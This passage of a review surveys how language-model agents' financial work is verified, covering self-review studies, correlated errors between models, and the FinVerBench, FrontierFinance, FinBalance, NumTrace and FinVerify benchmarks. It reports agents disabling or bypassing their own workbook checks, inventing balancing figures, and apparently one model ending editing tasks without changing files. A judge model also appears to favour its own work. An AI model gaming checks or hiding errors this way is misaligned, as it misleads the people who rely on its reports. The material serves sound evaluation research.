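An agent can fail the last test without having typed in a number or broken a link, because a value that is wrong before the input changes will usually be wrong afterwards too. The drop from the second column to the third, between 5 and 19 points, is therefore a better guide to how often workbooks fail to respond properly to the change. It is still only a rough guide, because the two sets of criteria don't test exactly the same cells.

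Many of the values were wrong for simple reasons. Kundurthy and colleagues found cash payments with the wrong sign, figures lined up with the wrong year, 5% entered as 5.0, and cash flows discounted from the wrong end of the period. A workbook with any of these errors can recalculate normally when an input changes and still give a wrong answer.

The test's expected result also has to be right. Kundurthy and colleagues illustrate the test by raising a discount rate from 8.5% to 10% and expecting the company's value to rise from $3,820 million to $4,205 million. In an ordinary valuation model, a higher discount rate lowers the value, so a correct workbook would fail that test.

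GPT-5.5 recalculated the workbook in every task and did best on the change-an-input tests, though it still failed more than 60% of them. Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 recalculated in fewer than half of their tasks and did worst. Recalculation may have helped, but with only five models, the pattern could also reflect differences in general ability.

On about 8% of the editing tasks, Sonnet 4.6 read parts of the workbook and then finished without changing the file. These unchanged files would pass any test for unintended changes.

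BlueFin measures how often the edits fail, not how many bad edits an ordinary reviewer would catch by changing an input or two. Its judge had expected values that experts had approved, which a reviewer normally lacks. But a reviewer can still check some relationships without a reference workbook. In the lease example, doubling the percentage increase should double the total rise in rent. In the agent's version, the rise goes from $16,000 to only $26,000, which reveals the typed-in number. If the agent had used a formula for tenant C, the rise would have doubled to $32,000 and the workbook would have passed this check, even with tenant E still missing.

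## Language models as checkers: self-review and FinVerBench

Recalculating, tracing and counting through every workbook by hand is slow, while a language model can read a company's main financial statements in a few seconds for a few cents. Its usefulness as a checker depends mostly on whether it repeats the mistakes of the model it checks and how often it flags correct work.

### Four ways to get a second opinion

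In the earlier example, an agent compared product revenue ($500 million) with the previous year's total revenue ($480 million) and reported growth of 4.2% instead of 12.5%. A model can check this result in four common ways.

| Design | What it shares with the first answer | What would probably happen here |
|---|---|---|
| The same model reviews its answer | The model, the documents and the first line of reasoning | It confirms that 500 is 4.2% more than 480 |
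| The same model solves the task again from scratch | The model and the documents | It picks the right row if the first choice was a slip, and the wrong one again if it tends to misread such tables |
| A second model judges the answer | The documents, and often the first model's explanation | It notices the mismatch if it goes back to the filing, but may accept a tidy explanation |
| Several models solve the task and vote | The documents, and probably much of their training data | They outvote one model's slip, but not a misreading that most of them share |

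If the search tool had retrieved the wrong year's report, all four designs would start from it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a critique is not external evidence just because a separate model call generated it. A checker gets new evidence by opening the filing, running a calculation or querying the ledger, and the first model can do that as well as a second one.

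### When a model reviews its own answer

In the best-known early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. In *CRITIC* (2023), tools supply that feedback. The model writes an answer, criticises it using a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and revises it. It repeats the last two steps until it finds nothing wrong or runs out of attempts.

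Self-review without tools can lower accuracy because it spoils some right answers while it repairs some wrong ones. If a is the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then:

Change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Zhang (2026) measured both rates for a range of open-weight models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*. Llama-3.1-70B first answered 89% of yes-or-no questions about a text correctly. When it reviewed its answers, it corrected 122 of 349 wrong ones (35%) but changed 159 of 2,921 right ones to wrong (5.4%), so its accuracy fell by about one point. With the same two rates, a model that started with less than about 87% of its answers right would have become more accurate.

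When the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B reviewed its answers to school arithmetic problems, it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. Only 17% of its answers had been right to begin with, however, so its accuracy still rose to 43%. A more accurate agent therefore has more right answers that self-review could make wrong. Across all the models, self-review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions and 10 of 28 on arithmetic.

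The wording of the review prompt also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five review prompts for the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, with a neutral prompt lowering it least. Pushing the models harder to change their answers introduced more errors than it corrected.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a set of models that included some newer ones. On logic puzzles whose answers must satisfy a list of conditions, self-review removed about two-thirds of errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%. On very hard expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%, because its review corrected 10.6% of all answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong.

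The puzzles are easier to review because the model can test its answer against each condition in turn. Some financial errors can be checked the same way, such as a balance sheet where assets don't equal liabilities plus equity. But a statement like "growth was 4.2%" contains no contradiction, so the model has to detect that it used the wrong kind of revenue. Self-review is therefore likely to work best on errors that ordinary code could also catch.

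### Whether a different model makes different mistakes

A second model should at least be less biased toward the first one's reasoning. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* by having models judge solutions from themselves, from related models and from other model families. Checking helped most when the solution came from another family and least when it came from the model itself. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or related models.

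One reason may be that newer reasoning models already check their work as they go, which leaves fewer errors for a second pass to find. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions.

Still, different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even when different companies made them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

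Different models' calculation errors also overlap somewhat. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compared five models on 500 everyday calculations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which come from unrelated companies, tended to succeed and fail on the same ones, with a correlation of 0.65.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim. If the first accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second accepts p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

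p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 4%. In one of the comparisons by Gorbett and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With those correlations, both checkers would accept 9.8% of false claims if they came from the same family and 8.2% if they came from different families. Replacing one of the same-family checkers with another from that family that accepts only 10% of false claims would lower the figure to 6.3%, so in this example a more accurate checker helps more than one from a different family.

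Pairing models from different families changed the share of false claims that both accepted by less than one percentage point. The share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. These figures come from 15 open-weight models and from classifiers applied to the models' internal activations instead of their written answers, so they are only a rough guide to the best current models.

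This result need not conflict with that of Lu and colleagues, because the two studies set different tasks. Lu and colleagues had models judge model-written solutions, where a checker can favour reasoning like its own. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge fixed statements that neither had written. Using a checker from a different model family probably removes some of the favouritism but leaves most of the shared misconceptions.

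### Why more votes add little

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. This error rate would probably be lower for clear-cut questions, because the task included many sentences that people also disagree about.

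A majority vote can even do worse than the best single model. In the Colombian law test, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gives no way to identify which one. Sometimes every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored more than about 95%.

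Disagreement between two checkers is more informative than agreement. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, a second checker disagreed with about 40% of the better checker's wrong acceptances. A company could send those cases to a person, but the other roughly 60% would pass because both checkers accepted them.

### FinVerBench: accounts with one planted error

Besides accepting wrong answers, a checker can fail by rejecting right ones. Panda (2026) found in *FINVERBENCH* that many models do this when they check financial statements.

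The benchmark uses the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large American companies. Panda took the figures from XBRL, the tagging format in which companies file them, and kept an average of 37 current-year lines per company. A program then made faulty versions by raising or lowering one figure, usually by 0.5% to 20%. Some changes break a sum within a statement, some make net income or cash differ between two statements, and some break the link to the previous year.

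The models had to say whether each set of statements contained an error. The main test had 43 clean sets and 62 with a planted error. Panda had removed three other sets with planted errors because the altered figure did not appear in the text that the models received.

Every model got the same prompt, which contained a checklist of relationships to test step by step and an instruction to ignore small rounding differences. Fourteen runs finished.

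| Model | Planted errors found | Clean statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the clean statements. The seven in the last row flagged every statement, so their perfect detection rate doesn't show that they can tell statements with errors from clean ones. A majority vote of the fourteen would still have flagged at least 41 of the 43 clean statements, even though one model correctly flagged none of them.

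### Correct arithmetic on incomplete accounts

Panda reviewed GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that in 39 the model had correctly calculated a real difference but misunderstood it. For Cisco, it added cash, customer receivables and inventory and got $18.2 billion, but the balance sheet listed total current assets of $35.0 billion. The missing $16.8 billion consisted of other current assets, such as prepaid expenses, which the shortened statements left out.

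The prompt was partly responsible for the false alarms. Its checklist included a test of whether cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets. For most real companies they don't, so a model that follows the list literally will find a "discrepancy" almost every time. Ordinary code had the same problem when Panda gave it similar rules. With 15 relationships that held exactly in the clean data, a program found about half of the planted errors and raised no false alarms. With 30, including some that relied on incomplete lines, it caught every error but also flagged every clean statement.

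Panda wrote another prompt, which warns the model not to assume that the visible lines make up the whole total, but did not test it. Only MiniMax M2.5 was tested with more than one prompt, and it flagged every clean statement with each of them. The checklist probably causes many false alarms, but nobody has measured how many a better prompt would prevent.

Number formatting in the statements also affected the results. A 0.5% change turns $532 million into $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes cited these decimals as evidence of an error. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the share of errors Claude Sonnet 4 found fell from 100% to 79.0% (49 of 62), still with no false alarms. Qwen 3's share fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick's did not change. Panda did not test the other models on the rounded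 version.

For these reasons, Panda draws a conclusion about the test and declines to rank the models. The table shows how they did with one questionable checklist and one revealing number format, either of which could have changed their order. But Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the correct statements and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, flagged all of them, so a company has to test its checker on correct statements as well as wrong ones, and test it again after every upgrade.

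The planted errors are also simpler than many real ones. Each faulty set has a single random change, but someone who inflates revenue on purpose usually adjusts other lines to match.

### When most alarms are false

On the rounded statements, Claude Sonnet 4 found 79% of errors and raised no false alarms. The test included only 43 clean statements, though, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%, and even a low rate matters a great deal when errors are rare.

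Suppose a company checks 10,000 sets of statements, 2% of which are wrong. The checker finds 79% of the 200 wrong sets, which is 158. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it also flags 490 of the 9,800 correct ones. Only 158 of its 648 alarms, about a quarter, are right.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Real errors flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 158 | 100% |
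| 1% | 98 | 158 | 62% |
| 5% | 490 | 158 | 24% |
| 8.2% | 804 | 158 | 16% |

All four rows are consistent with what Panda observed, and telling them apart would take hundreds of clean statements. The mix of cases in a benchmark also hides the problem. In Panda's test, 59% of the statements were wrong, so 96% of the alarms from a checker with a 5% false alarm rate would be correct.

A checker can save a lot of work even if most of its alarms are false. At $300 to investigate each alarm, the figure from the JPMorgan section's cost example, 648 alarms cost about $194,000, or $1,230 for each error found. Investigating all 10,000 sets would cost $15,000 per error. However, reviewers who see three false alarms for every real one may stop reading them carefully. Errors would also remain in 42 of the 9,352 unflagged sets.

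The company could reduce the false alarms by acting only when two checkers object. If two such checkers erred independently, 84% of their joint alarms would be right, although they would find only 125 of the 200 errors. If their verdicts had a correlation of 0.36 on both correct and wrong statements, 42% of the joint alarms would be right. If the second checker always gave the same verdict as the first, as seven of the models did in FinVerBench, it would not reduce the false alarms at all.

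### FrontierFinance: how little the agents checked

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents build whole financial models with only a desktop and a command line, and no separate checker. Its 25 tasks include modelling the buyout of the games company Electronic Arts. On the ten tasks that people also attempted, the finance professionals took 18 hours on average, while the agents took about an hour or less.

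Experts or trained annotators graded those ten. The professionals scored 77.2% on average, GPT-5.4 scored 70.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.8%. GPT-5.4 beat the professional on three tasks. The graders thought six of Opus's ten models would be quicker to rebuild than to repair, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and one of the professionals'.

Neither agent showed "meaningful self-verification", not even basic consistency checks. Sometimes an agent built a check into the workbook but bypassed it or set it up so that it did nothing. Balance sheets often balanced only because the agent had entered an implausible made-up value, much like the invented transactions in AccountingBench.

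Opus scored lower than GPT-5.4, even though it often opened its spreadsheets in LibreOffice to look them over before submitting them and GPT-5.4 generally did not. Looking at a finished sheet can reveal an empty column or an error message, but a made-up balancing figure is harder to spot because it looks like any other number.

These agents date from early 2026, and nothing in the simple harness made them check their work. Newer agents build more checks into their workbooks, but some summary cells in MBABench-2.0 could show "OK" even when a check was broken, which suggests that the quality of the checks hasn't always kept up.

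Krumdick and colleagues also tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge of the finished models. When it had only a general description of good work, its scores correlated at 0.20 with the human graders' scores. A detailed rubric raised the correlation to 0.63, but the judge still gave the agents higher marks than the human graders did. It also appeared to favour its own work, rating Sonnet 4.6's models slightly above those of the larger Opus 4.6. The human graders did not score Sonnet's models, so the size of the bias is unknown.

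## Returning ledger differences to the model: FinBalance

A model that reviews its own answer usually has no new information, but code can provide some by recalculating part of the answer and sending back any differences. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on bookkeeping. The models' balance sheets improved a great deal, but the models became worse at warning that a company's documents contradict each other.

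### From documents to a balance sheet

Each FinBalance task covers a month, a quarter or a year at a fictional business. The model receives the text of the business's invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents, along with the opening balances and a list of permitted accounts. The easiest tasks have about 8 to 12 documents and the hardest about 25 to 35, some of them irrelevant. The model must write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and draw up the closing balance sheet. If the documents contradict each other, it should instead give a warning and a code for the type of contradiction.

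In one task, a manufacturer receives an invoice for £37,480.16 when the pound is worth $1.3234, so it owes $49,601.24. By the time it pays, the pound has risen to $1.3720 and the payment costs $51,422.78. These events require three of the task's 23 entries.

| Debit | Credit | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials inventory | Accounts payable | $49,601.24 |
| Accounts payable | Cash | $49,601.24 |
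| Foreign exchange loss | Cash | $1,821.54 |

In another task, an invoice charges no sales tax because the customer has an exemption certificate, but the certificate has expired and a tax notice gives the California rate as 8.25%. The correct answer is the code for an exemption conflict, with no entries and no balance sheet. The main test has 480 consistent tasks and 230 contradictory ones, ten for each of 23 types of contradiction.

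A program produces the official answers from business scenarios, accounting policies, tax rules and document templates that people wrote. It picks transactions within those rules, generates the documents, and posts the transactions to its own ledger, which gives the correct entries and balance sheet. For a contradictory task, it builds a consistent set of documents and then alters it. A certified accountant reviewed a smaller set of 143 tasks, asked for minor fixes to seven and rejected none.

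This method guarantees that the answers follow the program's rules, but the documents can still be odd. The manufacturer's invoice is for a "consulting sprint" and "foreign-currency support", yet the official entry records the cost as raw materials. If a model treated these services as an expense, as most accountants would, FinBalance would mark its balance sheet wrong.

### Two scores for one answer

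The first score compares the model's own balance sheet with the official one, and every section has to match to the cent. For the second score, code replays the model's journal entries by applying them to the opening balances, then compares the resulting balance sheet, rather than the model's own, with the official one.

Suppose a company opens with $10,000 in cash. The model correctly records $3,000 coming in and $1,000 going out, but reports closing cash of $11,000 instead of $12,000. Its answer fails the first test and passes the second.

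| Model | Own balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Entries submitted, as a share of the number expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

Four of the six models often wrote entries that led to the right balance sheet but added them up incorrectly. Grok-4.3 had only a small gap between its entries and its totals, partly because it submitted so few entries that its balance sheets were consistent but incomplete. GPT-5 had no gap, and it was the only model that Tumpati and colleagues ran with reasoning on, at a low setting. The others had to write their totals without first working through the sums, which probably explains much of their gap.

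A company's accounting software normally calculates the balance sheet from the ledger, so the replay score is a better guide to how useful a model's entries would be. Even by that measure, the best model succeeded only slightly more than half the time. On foreign-currency tasks, Gemini and GPT-5 each got 8% right and the other four models got none.

### One revision with the differences in hand

In the repair step, code replays the model's entries and compares the result with the model's own balance sheet, section by section. If a section's totals differ, the code sends the model both totals and the difference, such as $48,500 submitted for current assets, $51,300 replayed, and a difference of −$2,800. The model then gets one chance to revise its answer. The message includes nothing from the official answer and doesn't identify any faulty entry.

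Tumpati and colleagues tested returning ledger differences to the model on the 143-task set with Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3 235B. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points with all three models. Prompts that gave Gemini a procedure, or told it to check its work, changed its score by at most 2.5 points.

The message contains no official answers, but whenever the entries are right, the replayed total is correct and the model only has to copy it. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) found that this kind of help matters most. In the study, small models planned moves in text games and were told when a command was invalid. With the game's ordinary error message, one model won 14 of 50 games. It won 18 when the message also gave the failed command and its position in the plan, and 36 when the message listed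 the valid commands as well.

Another way to use the ledger is to generate several drafts and use code to choose the best one. Tumpati and colleagues compared this with revision on 45 tasks where Gemini's entries were right but its balance sheet was wrong. Choosing the best of three drafts produced a correct balance sheet on 13 tasks (28.9%), while one revision did so on 38 (84.4%). These tasks favour revision, however, because the feedback always contained the right totals. Code could have replaced Gemini's totals with the replayed ones and got all 45 right without calling the model again.

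For a company that only wants the sums to be right, replacing the totals is the better design. Having the model revise its work is better only if a difference leads it to find a mistake in its entries, and these 45 tasks can't test that.

Programming studies also differ on whether revising a failed program works better than starting again. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small models did about as well or better when they wrote a new program without seeing the failed one. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), stronger models did at least as well by revising as by starting again.

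The replay also ran automatically, whereas models rarely used calculators and search tools that were merely available to them. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) reports something similar for agents auditing synthetic Brazilian tax filings. The agents could call a rules engine at any time, but in about 40% of runs they used up their 60 tool calls without reporting any findings. The better agent's errors had an expected cost of 12,331 reais per run, compared with 9,140 for the rules engine alone. Combining both sets of findings afterwards lowered the cost to 5,073. These figures are only suggestive because the agents could open a file that revealed the types of planted error.

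### Fewer warnings about contradictions

The repair step lowered scores on the contradictory tasks, where a correct answer needs both a warning and the right code. Gemini's score fell by 13 points, Qwen's by 17 and Haiku's by 52. Only 23 of the 143 tasks are contradictory, so these falls amount to 3, 4 and 12 tasks. Gemini's fall was not statistically significant. The accountant also thought the official code was a loose fit in three of the 23 tasks.

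After a second round of feedback, Gemini produced four more correct balance sheets out of 120 but lost two more of the 23 contradictions. This brought its total loss to five contradictions, which was statistically significant.

Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback pushes models to reconcile contradictory documents when they should report the contradiction. If the first answer contains no warning, the code sends the model the differences between totals, and the model uses its revision to make the totals agree. Nothing prompts it to check whether the documents can be reconciled.

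This is plausible, but it can't explain the whole fall. A contradiction the models missed in their first answers already counted as a miss, so missing it again doesn't lower the score. For the score to fall, the models must have withdrawn or changed some correct warnings, or given fewer correct warnings in their first answers than in the original test. Comparing the first and revised answers task by task would show which happened.

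*Beyond QASecClaw* (Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen, 2026) reports a similar effect of feedback on a small coding model, which had to judge whether 32 Java programs satisfied a stated property. When the model saw the raw output of a verification tool, its correct verdicts rose from about 13 to 22 and its wrong ones from 1 to 7, while the number of undecided programs fell from about 18 to 3. Without the model, the tool and a second automatic test together got 26 right and none wrong, and left 6 undecided.

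The FinBalance trade-off is also worse than the point changes suggest. Code can always detect a balance sheet that disagrees with its own entries, but if a model's output hides a contradiction, the error goes undetected because the totals agree and the replay passes.

With feedback, Haiku got roughly 30 more balance sheets right per 100 consistent sets of documents, but missed roughly 52 more contradictions per 100 contradictory sets. At those rates, if a missed contradiction is as harmful as a wrong balance sheet, the repair step is worth using as long as fewer than 37% of sets are contradictory. If a missed contradiction is ten times as harmful, the limit falls to about 5%.

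### Checking for contradictions separately

One possible remedy is to ask the model about contradictions in a separate call. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, gave six models short tax cases with contradictory facts, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately. When asked to calculate the tax, the four most accurate models declined to answer in at most 15% of these cases. When the same models only had to check the facts, they flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Withholding the answer whenever this check found a contradiction lowered accuracy on consistent cases by 0 to 5.1 points.

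A bookkeeping system could run such a check first and prevent the repair step from cancelling a warning. Tumpati and colleagues did not test this, and it would probably work less well on their tasks than in the tax cases, where the two contradictory statements appeared in one short description. In FinBalance, they can be in different documents. Across all six models in the main test, 98% of attempts identified a bank statement whose closing balance didn't match its transactions, but only 23% identified a claim for recoverable tax that the documents didn't support. FinBalance scores warnings only on contradictory tasks, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms an extra check would raise.

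The feedback could also be more specific about what is wrong. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a checker for answers about company filings that reports wrong numbers and missing evidence as separate problems. If it can't find a fact or formula it needs, it abstains and names what is missing. A ledger checker could likewise report a conflict between two documents instead of only a difference in totals.

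### Errors that the replay cannot detect

The replay uses the model's own entries, so it finds no difference if the model omits a bill or doubles its amount and repeats the mistake in its balance sheet. A model can also remove a real difference by changing a correct entry to match a wrong total, much as the AccountingBench agents invented transactions.

The replay doesn't use the citations. In Gemini's answers to the 143-task set, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. 57% of its entries were correct when citations weren't counted, but only 5% were correct when they were. A prompt that stressed citations reduced the citation error rate by only 1.4 points. Giving Gemini only the relevant documents reduced it by 26 points, so choosing among too many documents explains only about half of the problem.

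Some of the citations marked wrong are probably defensible, because the cited documents must match the official list exactly. In the foreign-currency example, the official entry for the payment cites the invoice and the payment advice but not the bank statement that shows the money leaving. A model that also cited the bank statement would fail, even though an auditor would find it useful. The finance professionals who reviewed the tasks also disagreed about how well some official citations supported the entries. The 52% is therefore an upper estimate of how often Gemini's citations would mislead someone.

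The replay can also miss wrong accounts. If an agent posts a trading gain to the wrong income account and draws up its balance sheet from that entry, the replay will find no difference to send back. Such errors may be much more common in real books. Gemini made only 85 errors in choosing an account across the 480 consistent tasks, but it worked with a fixed list of permitted accounts and fictional companies with uniform policies. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) asked 12 models to reproduce entries that seven real organisations had posted for cryptocurrency transactions. The typical task offered 569 accounts. In each model's best of three attempts, the amounts were right 97.8% of the time, but the account that mattered most was right only 56.3% of the time. Some of the choices marked wrong may have been reasonable, since the official answer was whatever the organisation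 had recorded.

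## Checking reported figures against company filings: NumTrace and FinVerify

At the end of 2022, the Point72 group of investment managers held 2,854,645 shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive. When asked for this figure, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. It had copied the number correctly from a holdings report, but the 256 shares belonged to just one firm in the group. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) call this a "right number, wrong account" error and measure how often agents make it. After classifying 190 wrong agent runs, Guan and colleagues designed FinVerify to catch such errors before anyone relies on the answer.

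### Three verdicts on one number

NumTrace gives each number in an agent's report three verdicts, one each from a value check, a binding check and a support check. If the agent calculated the number, the value check repeats the calculation with the agent's own inputs. The binding check covers five properties, including scope, which is how much a figure covers, such as one firm or a whole group. The support check tests whether the cited source is a current, official document that backs both the number and its meaning.

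The 256 shares pass the value check but fail the binding check on entity and scope. They also fail the support check because a row about one firm can't support a claim about the group. Other answers failed on the remaining properties.

| Property | Agent's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | ExxonMobil's debt due within a year: $4,892 million, which leaves out bank loans | $4,955 million |
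| Period | Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt at the end of fiscal 2026: $7,832 million, from a first-quarter report | $9,227 million |
| Unit | An entry in JPMorgan's executive pay table: $0.54 million | $542 |

Comparing these answers with a list of correct ones would show that they are wrong, but not why. It would also accept answers that are right by luck. One agent was asked for a limit on deferred pay in Apple's fiscal 2022 proxy statement, the document companies send shareholders before the annual meeting. It took the limit from the fiscal 2024 statement instead, but the limit was 50% in both.

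The rate of right-number-wrong-account errors is the share of claims that pass the value check minus the share that pass both the value and binding checks. You can't calculate it from the two checks' separate pass rates alone. Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 claims pass the value check and 90 pass the binding check. If the same ten claims fail both checks, the agent made no right-number-wrong-account errors. If ten claims fail one check and a different ten fail the other, it made ten.

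### What the 540 questions test

The questions draw on a fixed set of 2,163 documents from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) database. Of the 540 questions, 120 are about the financial statements of 30 large companies, 200 are about their executives' deferred pay, and 220 are about Form 13F, on which large investment managers list their holdings each quarter.

Form 13F has rules that aren't printed next to the numbers. Managers reported values in thousands of dollars until January 3, 2023, and in dollars from then on. An unchanged $5 million position would appear as 5,000 in a report filed in November 2022 and as 5,000,000 in one filed the next February, which looks like a thousandfold gain. Some amendments replace the earlier report, and others add to it. Several managers in a group may each report part of the holdings, and a column of cross-references determines which rows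 count toward the group's total.

Zhu and colleagues tested three models in the same restricted pipeline. Each model writes up to six search queries, each returning five passages. It then quotes the lines it needs, chooses formulas for the harness to calculate, and writes a short report. It has no web access or other tools.

Some of the errors probably come from this set-up. In a separate test with standard queries, six searches found all the necessary passages for only 57% of the questions, and for 10% of those about a manager's three largest positions. An agent that could keep searching might do better.

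### How often the number belonged to something else

Nearly all the numbers passed the value check. The first three columns of figures below are shares of scored claims, meaning those the code could check.

| Agent | Value check passed | Binding check passed | Right number, wrong account | Share of failing claims with this error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 81.8% |
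| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 67.5% |

On Form 13F, the error rate was 18.2% for Claude, 17.3% for GPT and 34.3% for DeepSeek, much higher than the 0.3% to 6.2% on financial statements and deferred pay. A reviewer who accepted every 13F figure whose digits matched the filing would accept a misattributed number about 18% of the time with Claude or GPT, and 37% of the time with DeepSeek.

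Questions about group totals made up 11% of the benchmark but produced 44% of these errors. About 91% of the claims in these answers passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the binding check. In half of the errors, the answer reported a single firm's position as the group's, as with Point72. The set includes only nine usable groups, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The definitions also raise the share of failing claims that count as binding errors. The value check ignores factors of a thousand, so a figure in the wrong scale counts as a binding error. A calculation with correct arithmetic but a wrong result also counts, because the agent must have used the wrong inputs or formula. Leaving out those calculation cases lowers the shares to 72%, 62% and 54%, still more than half for every agent.

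Claude and GPT declined to answer about 17% of the items, while DeepSeek declined only 3%, so DeepSeek's error rate may be higher partly because it answered harder items. The code couldn't score 37% of the numbers in Claude's reports, compared with 4% of GPT's. For these reasons, Zhu and colleagues don't rank the agents.

### Errors in the scoring program

Of 224 sampled failures that the first version of the scoring program reported in Claude's answers, 172 were the program's mistakes. Correcting these raised Claude's binding pass rate, the share of numbers whose meaning it got right, from 70.8% to 93.8% for the same answers.

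A financial analyst later checked 360 claims against the filings. When the results are weighted to represent all scored claims, about 20% of the program's binding failures were false alarms, and about 5% of its passes should have been failures. Passes are far more common than failures, so the mistaken passes outnumber the false alarms, and the analyst's verdicts imply a binding pass rate of 88.0%, slightly below the program's 90.6%. The program's check on group totals may also have been too lenient, since the analyst rejected 11 of the 14 group claims it had passed.

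### How FinVerify reaches a verdict

NumTrace's scoring program has the correct answers, but a company checking an agent's work usually doesn't. Without a reference answer, FinVerify looks for evidence that the agent's answer is right or wrong. Its standard form has five steps.

1. A language model reads the question, the evidence and the agent's work. It fills in a record of the quantity the question asks for, the calculation, and each number that went into it. For each number, it gives the period, unit and entity, along with an exact quote from the evidence.
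2. Code searches the evidence for each quote and checks that it contains the number. If either test fails, the code discards the quote, and the number no longer has a confirmed source.
3. Fixed rules decide which of five groups of checks apply. The language model has no part in this choice.
4. Code runs the checks. Each one passes, fails or abstains.
5. A final rule combines the results into accept, reject or abstain. A pass on one check can't make up for a violation or missing evidence on another.

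The five groups correspond to the types of error that Guan and colleagues identified in the 190 wrong runs.

| Group | What the checks test | When they apply | Share of the 190 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Whether each number appears in the evidence and matches the filed figure, if there is one | Always | 76.3% (145) |
| Definition | Whether the formula matches the standard definition or the one in the question | The metric has such a definition | 16.8% (32) |
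| Comparability | Whether the inputs have matching periods, units and entities, and the answer has the requested unit | Two inputs need to match, or the unit or scale needs checking | 4.2% (8) |
| Timing | Whether each cited document was public by a given date | There is a cut-off date | 1.6% (3) |
| Accounting | Whether the calculation gives the stated answer and agrees with the company's own sums | There is a calculation, or the company has filed a sum for the item | 1.1% (2) |

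These shares come from single, unchecked calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. The 76.3% is consistent with NumTrace's finding that agents rarely copy numbers wrongly, because the source group includes evidence that is genuine but wrong for the question. For example, looking up Walmart's total pre-tax income instead of its income from continuing operations counts as using the wrong source under this scheme, but would be a binding error on concept in NumTrace.

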